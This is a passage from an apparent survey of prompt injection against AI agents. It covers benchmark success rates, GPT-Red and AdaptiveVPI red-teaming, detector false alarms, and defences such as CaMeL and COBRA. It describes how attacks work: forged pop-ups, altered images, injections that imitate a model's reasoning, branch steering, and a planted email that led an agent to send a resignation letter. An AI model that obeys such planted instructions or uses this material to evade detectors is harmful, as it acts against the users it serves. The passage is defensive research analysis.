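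In the Fable 5.1 test, all the successful attacks again came through the fallback model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may well have included the strongest attacks.

#### Other developers' models

Comparisons between companies mostly rely on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions that worked on several models. The July version had 28 scenarios. Single attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, succeeded 3.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 models Terra and Luna, and 2.0% for Opus 5. If all attacks on Sol had been equally likely to succeed, the chance for 15 attempts would have been 38% instead of 20.0%,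 so Sol's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios.

By September the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 670 additional attacks. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The newer attacks probably explain much of the increase, although this version of the test also included fallbacks. Fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, so a score is hard to interpret without its date.

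Anthropic published these comparisons and helped create the benchmark, so readers might reasonably suspect a bias towards Claude. But the test conditions don't obviously favour it. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some. The September card also leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

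These figures do not establish how the newest models perform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. None of the rates given here is for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's rates of misaligned outcomes for GPT-6 Astra measure harm from ordinary requests, not resistance to an attacker, so they can't be used instead.

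#### How much of this involves images

The coding tests cover text in files and tool results. In the computer-use tests, the agent sees a graphical interface through screenshots. In the browser tests, the agent meets the attack either in a screenshot or by reading the page's contents. Anthropic doesn't report these two cases separately, so the cards can't show whether Claude resists an instruction better in page text or in an image. The cards also have no separate results for sound or video.

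Direct comparisons between screens and text conflict. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Opus 4.6 had shown the same pattern more strongly, resisting all 200 attempts in a coding environment. But when Shade attacked Fable 5.1, it succeeded far less often in computer use (0.07%) than in coding (9.26%). Fallbacks account for most of that coding figure, and the attacker was different, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the image.

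The case most relevant to the bug report would be an agent that writes code after looking at a stranger's screenshot and recording. Neither set of tests matches this case, because the coding tests use a different kind of input and the computer-use tests involve different actions.

### How rates of 0% and 90% can both be right

Academic studies of image attacks have reported success rates around 90%, while Anthropic reports rates near zero for some of its products. Either set of results is misleading on its own, because most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers tested. The effect of each difference is easiest to see in studies that changed one condition and kept the rest about the same.

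| What changed | System | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, computer use | 0.54% | 7.14% |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.8, browser use | 0.08% | 31.5% |
| Number of attempts, 1 or 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Strength of the attacker | Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Definition of success | Five small open models, AgentHijack | 20.3% | 84.5% |

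The last row compares changing the computer as the attacker wanted with only making the model produce the attacker's text. MMA-SafetyBench counted predicted clicks, which fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic's browser test used a program inside each environment to check whether the injection had succeeded.

Success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Han and colleagues got their high rates on older, mostly small models, while in *Repeat-After-Me* altered pictures hardly ever worked on the leading closed models. The high rates are therefore good evidence about open models, but not about Claude or GPT.

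Not every high rate is due to old models or generous definitions of success, though. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts with text attacks on Opus 5, which was a current commercial model at the time. Persistent revision also made image attacks far more successful in *Repeat-After-Me*. The attacker's effort seems to explain more of the gap than the age of the models does.

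A near-zero attack success rate shows that the attacks in that test have mostly stopped working. This is useful because many real attackers will copy known attacks rather than invent new ones. It is much weaker evidence that a product can resist an attacker who has time to develop an attack specifically for it.

### How often anyone tries

A laboratory test makes sure that the agent meets an attack. Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the model always encounters the planted instruction. Outside the laboratory, most pages, emails and bug reports contain no attack, and the expected number of successful ones is:

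$$\text{successes}=N\times q\times s$$

*N* is the number of outside items an agent reads, *q* is the share that contain a planted instruction, and *s* is the success rate. Only *s* comes from system cards.

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of successful attacks depends on *q*. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 outside items a year and obeys 2% of planted instructions. If one item in 100,000 is hostile, a user should expect one successful attack every 500 years. If one item in 100 is hostile because someone is targeting the project, the user should expect two a year with the same model.

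Average success rates also don't show how the damage would be distributed. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand people whose agents summarise their inboxes. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of being fooled, the attack would succeed on about one of them. But the agents may all run the same model and receive the same text, so the attack is more likely to work on a large share of them or on none. An attacker who tests emails in advance will send only those that work.

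Counting attacks by their results would miss many of them. An agent that ignores a planted instruction may not mention it, so the user never learns it was there. If the attack succeeds, the attacker has a strong reason to keep the agent's reply looking normal, as the competition required. Reported incidents will therefore tend to be attacks that succeeded but were poorly hidden.

The alternative is to search for planted instructions directly, which is feasible for text. Anyone can scan public web pages and GitHub repositories for passages that address an AI system, especially ones hidden from human readers. A repository's history may show who added a passage, but it is harder to work out why. Someone might hide a line on a page to steal data or to get a product recommended, as with the flat listing in OpenAI's example. A job applicant might do it to get a CV approved. Researchers plant instructions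 to test agents, and some text that looks like an attack is only an example in documentation, such as the release notes that made a chatbot act like a gerbil. A raw count would include all of these, and many would never have worked on a current model.

No one seems to have published a count of prompt injections in images, recordings or videos. A scan would have to read the text in every picture, and to find instructions that appear only after shrinking, it would have to resize each picture the way a particular harness does. Sound would need transcription, which can miss a signal meant for an audio encoder. Printed signs and sounds played in a room may leave nothing online to scan. The image attacks on coding assistants disclosed in July 2026, InkJect and Ghostcommit, were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks can work but give little evidence of how often criminals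 use them.

The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks through images and sound are rare. They may still be rare because text attacks are easier to write and test, and often work. Attackers would have more reason to switch to images if defences against text attacks improved faster than defences against image attacks.

The companies that run agents are in the best position to measure how often attacks are tried. Anthropic's probes already inspect tool results in many of its products, so it could count how often they raise an alarm in real use, by type of input. The July and September cards give success rates in tests but no such count. The raw count would need checking before use. If one item in 100,000 were hostile and the probes wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

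## Training and detectors

A developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions and add checks in case it follows them anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI do both for their browser agents.

### Rewards for resisting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic uses this method to teach Claude to resist prompt injection, planting instructions in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent.

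The reward has to depend on the user's task as well. If the calendar agent earned a reward just for disobeying the stranger, it could score perfectly by never opening the bug report. The simplest reward that avoids this is:

$$r=T\times(1-A)$$

*T* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, *A* is 1 if the attack succeeds, and each is 0 otherwise. An agent gets no reward if it ignores the bug report, or if it fixes the date but also deletes the login check. The rewards developers actually use are probably more complicated.

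A harder problem is finding enough attacks to train on. A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks tends to learn the patterns in that collection. This may be why the models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted ordinary injections but often followed injections that imitated the models' own reasoning.

Developers therefore build models that generate attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea to prompt injection and found it difficult partly because attackers have many different goals, and no single grader can recognise them all. For example, a grader that detects a stolen password won't detect that an agent has switched languages because of an instruction on a web page.

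A year later, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could try each draft attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

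### GPT-Red

OpenAI's current attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against the models it attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training run that started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. A round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task, a defending model, a place where outside material enters, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing simulated private data.
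2. GPT-Red writes an attack, testing drafts on the defender as it goes.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules about what an outsider could change. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task and meets the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

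The rules let GPT-Red alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions. This gives it about as much control as a stranger who files a bug report.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker study each one. In a smaller experiment on conflicts between system and user instructions, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

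OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The test used a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red's developers and Ye's team had independently discovered attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. These attacks worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 when sent directly through chat, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can evidently repair a known weakness, though these figures don't show whether the model now tracks who wrote a passage or has just learned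 to spot this particular imitation.

Wallace and colleagues tested for that kind of overfitting by keeping some material out of training, including the strongest half of one set of attacks and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 defended successfully more than 50% of the time on all of this material, and 89% of the time on some of it. This is good evidence that resistance carries over to new cases. The model still failed in many cases, although grading errors may account for some of them.

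How well a model resists its developer's own attacks may not predict how well it resists other people's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks written by people, the order was reversed, and Luna was the easiest to hijack.

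### Training on images and sound

GPT-Red also trained with images. In some tasks, it could alter a small part of a web page, such as an advertisement, that a computer-use agent would see in a screenshot. In others, it used an image generator to add a picture to search results or replace a retrieved document. A replacement had to keep the facts the user needed, so that the defender could still complete the task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it.

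Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multimodal tasks, and they give no separate results for images. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for manipulated images, deceptive buttons and hidden text, but its published rates combine all three. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for any modality.

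None of these accounts describes training against instructions hidden in sound or video. Models may transfer some of what they learn from text to other media, as GPT-5.6 did from other tasks to coding, but the attacks in that comparison were written in both cases. Sansoterra and colleagues found only partial transfer from text to images in their training experiments. The maintainer therefore has some reason to expect a current model to resist an instruction in the stranger's screenshot, but much less reason to expect it to resist one in the narration.

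### Detectors, guards and warnings

Developers can add three kinds of defence without retraining the agent:

- An input detector examines a page, screenshot or file and flags anything that looks like an attack. It could catch the forged notice in the stranger's screenshot before the agent plans any changes.
- An action guard compares each proposed action with the user's request. Deleting a login check has no obvious connection to a date bug, so the guard might block it even if nobody had noticed the forged notice.
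- A prompt warning tells the agent to distrust instructions in outside material. Some versions include worked examples of an agent refusing to follow them.

An input detector can miss an attack that looks ordinary, an action guard can miss a harmful step that seems to be part of the task, and a warning depends on the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

Input detectors can still make a large difference. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension, running three 2025 models, against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, both had an attack success rate of 13.8%. An updated set of safeguards, including better classifiers, cut the rates to 2.0% and 1.9%. For Opus 4.5, the original safeguards had lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the updated ones lowered it to 1.4%.

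### AdaptiveVPI

Those classifiers are Anthropic's own, so outsiders can't easily examine them. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested published defences using a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. It has 360 attack pages, half for computer-use agents and half for browser-use agents. Each half combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three aims: getting the agent to download a file, fill in a login form or grant a permission.

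The pop-ups hide where their buttons lead behind routine notices, such as an expired session or a request to allow notifications. The benchmark records how far each attack gets:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types something into the login form or grants the permission.

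A download needs only one click on the pop-up, so it counts only towards compromise. The researchers took all three measures from web addresses, recorded actions and server logs, so they didn't have to rely on another language model as a judge.

The main agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without any defence, the attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested 11 defences on the browser-use agent and 10 on the computer-use agent. They first used fixed pages, then let an adaptive attacker revise the pages using the defence's feedback. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights.

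The table shows compromise rates before and after the revisions. SnapGuard and WARD-2B are input detectors, and DeAction is an action guard. In-Context Defense adds worked examples to the prompt.

| Defence | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
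| Three prompt warnings | 89.4–93.7% → 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% → 98.7–99.3% |

Across all the defences, the adaptive attacker compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. On average, the defended agents did no better against revised pages than an undefended agent did against the original ones.

SnapGuard was the best defence against fixed pages but lost the most effectiveness when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a statistical check on the page's appearance, which has little to do with whether a notice is deceptive. DeAction lost the least effectiveness on the browser-use agent, but it had stopped few attacks there even before the attacker adapted.

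Most of the other defences failed even against attacks that had not been adapted to them. WARD-2B, for example, reduced compromise to zero for both agents on the older VPI-Bench pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly, but made almost no difference on AdaptiveVPI's blander pop-ups. A detector that recognises suspicious wording can therefore get a perfect score on one benchmark and still be nearly useless against politely worded attacks.

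The prompt warnings did not help. The safety instruction in Cui and colleagues' tests did, but the attacks there were often more drastic. An agent deciding whether to click "Continue" on an expired session has much less evidence of an attack.

#### Where the attacks stopped

The three levels help to distinguish attacks that a defence stopped from attacks that would have failed anyway. With no defence, the browser-use agent always reached the attacker's page when there was one, but in 15.3% of those runs it did nothing there. A study that counted only completed attacks might credit a useless detector with preventing these failed attacks.

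When the attacker's pages were fixed, the computer-use agent reached one in 76.7% of the runs that included one, and the detector SnapGuard stopped it every time before it interacted with anything on the page. All the compromises came from downloads, about 73% of which succeeded, because a download took a single click and was over before SnapGuard had a second page to examine. After the attacker revised the pages, the agent's engagement with them rose from 0% to 83.3%.

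#### Limits of the test

These results come from small open models, so they are a poor guide to the leading commercial agents. The researchers also ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model, and a stronger guard might well have done better. But the attacker too was limited to Qwen3-VL-8B, with at most ten tries per page, so the rates aren't an upper limit.

Changing the agent's model did not stop the attacks. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had reliably fooled the original agent and tried them on two other open models behind the same defences. Average compromise rates were 84.1% for Gemma-4-12B-it and 94.7% for Muse-Glimmer-30B as browser-use agents, and 92.2% and 83.9%, respectively, as computer-use agents. An attacker could evidently develop pages against one model and reuse them on another, at least among models of this size.

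The definition of compromise slightly favors the attacker. It counted typing any text into the login form, even if the text wasn't a real password, and requesting a file, even if the download never finished.

### The cost of false alarms

A detector's false alarm rate matters as much as how many attacks it catches, because a detector that flagged every page would stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues ran each defence on harmless versions of the ten websites, half of them with an ordinary cookie banner. The input detectors raised no alarms in 60 runs per agent. DeAction interrupted 5 of 60 runs with the computer-use agent and 43 of 60 with the browser-use agent.

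DeAction is a poor trade-off for the browser-use agent because it lowered compromise by 19 percentage points on the fixed pages but interfered with 72% of harmless runs. One likely reason is that real tasks include steps the user never mentioned, such as closing a banner. The calendar agent might also have to edit a file that seems unrelated to dates, which a strict guard would block. In its intended use, DeAction explains why it flagged an action and lets the agent try something else, so a false alarm would be less disruptive than in this test, where any alarm ended the run.

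The researchers also tried to fix WARD-2B by retraining it on their attack pages. The retrained version stopped every attack in the test, but it raised many more false alarms on pop-ups that showed legitimate notices and had no malicious link.

| Measure | WARD-2B | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
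| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

Retraining seems to have made the detector more likely to flag pop-ups in general. It flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups adapted from VPI-Bench, while the original detector flagged none. The starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0% match those for the fixed pages, so the zeros probably don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

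What these rates mean for a user depends on how many pop-ups are hostile. If *q* is the hostile share, *d* the share of hostile pop-ups that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)f}$$

Suppose one pop-up in 100 is hostile and the detector catches every hostile one. Out of 10,000 pop-ups, it would flag all 100 hostile ones. At the lower false alarm rate of 38.9%, it would also flag about 3,851 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 2.5% of its alarms would be real. At the higher rate of 76.7%, about 1.3% would be real. Even at the lower rate, a user would see about 39 false alarms for each real one, and after dismissing those would probably dismiss the real one as well.

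Most users probably encounter fewer than one hostile pop-up in 100, and the rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1% in this example, or about 0.01% if one pop-up in 10,000 were hostile.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent meets five harmless pop-ups and each has an independent 38.9% chance of stopping it, the agent gets past all five only 9% of the time, compared with 95% at WARD-2B's original rate of 1.1%. The audio defence CADV had a similar problem in meeting rooms.

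### Several layers on a stronger model

Defenders can fairly reply that nobody should rely on a single fixed detector to protect a model against which nine in ten attacks would otherwise succeed. In Anthropic's July browser tests, few attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded even without safeguards, and none did with the strongest set, called auto mode. Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it tries to do, so Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently.

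If the layers really are independent, the chance that an attack gets through is:

$$P=s\times m_{\text{in}}\times m_{\text{out}}$$

Here *s* is the share of attacks the model obeys, and each *m* is the share that a layer misses. As a hypothetical example, if a model obeys 4% of attacks and two layers each miss 20%, then 0.16% of attacks would succeed. If the model obeyed 90%, 3.6% would succeed with the same layers.

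If an adaptive attacker gets each layer to miss 90% of attacks, only about 3% would succeed against the stronger model, compared with 73% against the weaker one. Layers therefore add most against attacks that aren't tailored to them. Once an attacker adapts, having a well-trained model matters most, although the model's own resistance can also fall, as the stronger Shade attacker showed on coding tasks.

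It is also doubtful that these defenses fail independently. The model, the input detector and the action guard could all treat a polite notice about an expired session as harmless, for the same reason. A guard that also received the destination of the notice's button would have information the others lack, so its mistakes should be more independent than those of a second detector given the same screenshot.

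Extra layers also add false alarms. The formula multiplies the layers' miss rates, but their false alarm rates roughly add up, so two independent layers that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions would together stop almost 10%. Anthropic's July card gives no false alarm rate for its browser results, so a score of 0% doesn't show how often auto mode would interrupt the maintainer's ordinary work. OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against injection left its normal abilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for this either.

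The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. In AdaptiveVPI, an alarm ended the task. Anthropic's browser classifiers instead adjust Claude's behavior when they detect a possible attack, which may let Claude finish the task. A detector that raises false alarms as often as the retrained WARD-2B would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the agent, but it might be acceptable as a low-compute filter that selects pop-ups for a slower, more careful check.

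## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training and detectors make injections less likely to succeed, but an attacker who adapts can still find some that work. A developer can therefore assume that the stranger's screenshot will sometimes fool the calendar agent, and restrict what a fooled agent can do. These restrictions don't have to recognise an attack, so they can hold against wording, pixels or sounds that nobody has seen before. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security for AI models sold as online services, points out that developers can also add them to commercial models.

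### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside material. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

If the maintainer wants a summary of the bug report, the privileged model has the controller fetch the report, store it under a label, and send the labeled content to the quarantined model. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller shows it to the maintainer. The privileged model sees only the labels, so an instruction in the screenshot can corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that edits the app.

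Fixing the bug is harder, because the model that edits the code needs information from the report. Willison allows the privileged model to receive answers that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list. The quarantined model could therefore fill in a form with the date shown, the date expected and a standard time zone. The stranger might still get a false time zone onto the form, but couldn't use it to request that the login check be deleted, because it has no field for such a request.

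The design treats everything the user supplies as trustworthy, and Willison warns that it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text. The maintainer's upload creates the same problem, so the harness has to send the stranger's recording to the quarantined model even though it came with the maintainer's request. Separating the recording this way is easy with a file but much harder with a live microphone.

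### Tracking where each value came from

A quarantined model can still do harm by supplying a false value. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker.

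DeepMind's system, CaMeL, deals with this in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before anything reads the outside material.
2. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
3. Any value derived from another inherits its tags. An address extracted from untrusted notes is therefore untrusted too.
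4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

In the calendar example, the tag marking the narration as a stranger's would stay attached through transcription, translation and summary. It would show a coordinating agent that the claim "the check needs to be removed" came from a stranger, even if another agent had reworded it.

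*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using text attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed more than any other defence. Progent, a simpler system that restricts the tools an agent can call and the values it can pass to them, reduced that share by at most 7 percentage points. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, from 52.4% to 7.7%.

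CaMeL also takes work to set up. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison, who has long experience in security, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do so. The planner must also know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that building a version for several cooperating agents required extending all the tool descriptions.

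Borrowing only part of the design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style gate, which checked an agent's shell commands against rules derived from the user's request, and a similar adaptation of Progent. Neither measurably improved security. The result covers only these adaptations, but it matters for coding agents because a single shell command can do almost anything.

### Planning without seeing the screen

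An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen before every action, but Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that screens are predictable enough for a planner to prepare in advance for most of what might appear. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the privileged model writes the whole plan before the system observes the screen, with a branch for each situation it can predict. A separate vision model then reports what is on the screen.

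To reproduce the date bug, the plan might check whether a browser is open and open one if not. It would then check for a cookie notice, click the accept button if there is one, add an event at 11:30, and record which day it appears on. At each step, the vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call compares the description with the planner's prediction, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

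This required a lot of engineering. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark of text-based tools. Roughly half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that a given run never used. Foerster and colleagues added general routines to the planner's instructions so that plans could dismiss cookie notices, recover from failed clicks and search for a button in two different ways. On 60 tasks that the vision model could do as an ordinary agent, the system solved 35 within three attempts with this guidance and 11 without it.

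The security guarantee is called control-flow integrity. In simplified form:

$$\pi=P(u),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_1,\ldots,o_t)\in A(\pi)$$

The planner makes a plan from the user's request. As the agent carries out the plan, it acts after each report from the vision model. The planner never receives these reports, so nothing on the screen can change the plan or add to the actions it permits. If the plan contains no step that edits a file, a forged notice on the screen can't add one.

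But the action still depends on the vision model's reports. A plan usually contains steps such as "click wherever the accept button is", and the vision model supplies the location.

### Steering among permitted branches

Suppose the stranger's report links to a demonstration page containing a forged cookie notice, and the maintainer asks the agent to reproduce the bug there. The vision model detects a cookie notice, so the interpreter takes the plan's branch for cookie notices, and the agent clicks a button that leads to another site. The agent has followed its plan throughout, but if the next step is to sign in, it may type the maintainer's password into the stranger's form.

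Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. How much harm it can do depends on what the plan already contains:

| Attacker's aim | What the attack requires |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to another site | One search for something predictable, such as a cookie notice |
| Make the task fail | One search that the attacker can misdirect |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already submits something, and at least two false reports that agree |
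| Steal data | A plan that reads something and then sends something, with false reports at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible |

The third row may be too optimistic for some plans. If the maintainer asks the agent to publish a release once the screen shows that the tests have passed, one false report might be enough to make the agent publish it.

Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first used another model to compare the vision model's answer with the page's underlying elements, and the second added an independent model that checked the screenshot. In tests with different types of advertisement, the first flagged 6 of 10 forged cookie notices and the second flagged 5 of 10. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, usually by mistaking a real cookie notice for a fake. In a separate demonstration, an advertisement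 with altered pixels got past both checks by making the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason. That attack required the vision model's weights, which are public. The tests are small, but they suggest that checking one model's perception with another has the same problems as using a detector.

#### Limits for each branch

A follow-up study, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), describes COBRA, which restricts what each branch can do even if the vision model is wrong. The planner also lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use, and ordinary software checks every outgoing web request and tool call against that list. It checks requests rather than clicks because a click could either open a preview or submit a payment. Permissions expire when the agent leaves a branch.

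In 74 test cases, branch steering succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, only slightly less than the 90.5% against an ordinary agent. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and wrongly interfered with only 4 of 138 harmless cases. The same researchers built the benchmark and the defence, and designed each group of attacks around one of COBRA's protections. The perfect blocking rate therefore shows that the protections work as designed, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

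The limits have to be quite detailed. In tests on another benchmark, a list of permitted sites blocked all five attacks that contacted an outside site but none of the 14 that misused a permitted one. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a bug report, and the attacker tried to make the agent add an access key to a code project on the same site. Blocking all 19 attacks required a description of every operation a site offers, which few sites publish. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that generates these descriptions, and they covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks.

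COBRA can't check what free text means, so it might allow a public comment regardless of its content. It also checks only web requests and calls to approved tools, so a program that writes directly to the maintainer's files bypasses it. COBRA therefore doesn't protect the calendar app's login check.

### Checking every branch before the plan runs

A written plan has another advantage, because software can examine all of it before the agent does anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert a CaMeL plan into a map of every route that the program could take. A model checker, a program that tests such maps exhaustively, then looks for a route that breaks a rule. The maintainer might want this one:

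$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{publish}\Rightarrow\text{approved})$$

**AG** means "at every point on every route". The rule requires the plan to obtain the maintainer's approval before publishing any release. If some route breaks the rule, the checker returns that route as a counterexample and the planner can repair the plan. Such a rule should also limit branch steering, since it holds on whichever branch the attacker chooses.

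CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules about the order and completion of steps in a security team's work, with one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, although the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express.

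The checker can't verify whether a report about the screen is true. It also rejects some safe plans because it treats values as untrusted when it can't determine their source and considers paths through loops that might never occur. On 97 harmless tasks planned by Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, both systems blocked the same 17. CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51, without asking a user to approve the exceptions. In 22 of the other tasks, both systems allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted, which is a planning failure rather than a security failure.

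### The cost in completed tasks

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent in one attempt. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first.

The next table compares agents given the same number of attempts. UI-TARS is a small open model. The last two rows best show how much advance planning reduces performance, because one model does all the work in both columns.

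| Model | Attempts per task | Ordinary agent | Agent that plans in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as planner in the last column | 1 | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as planner in the last column | Up to 5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Up to 5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The first row is for CaMeL-NOVA, and the others are for COBRA, which was tested on a different version of the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, the agent that planned in advance completed about a quarter fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. It completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 35 for the ordinary agent, but 18 of 23 code editor tasks, compared with 14.

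Better planners may lessen this drawback. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5, while changing the vision model made little difference. The extra computation is manageable, at 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

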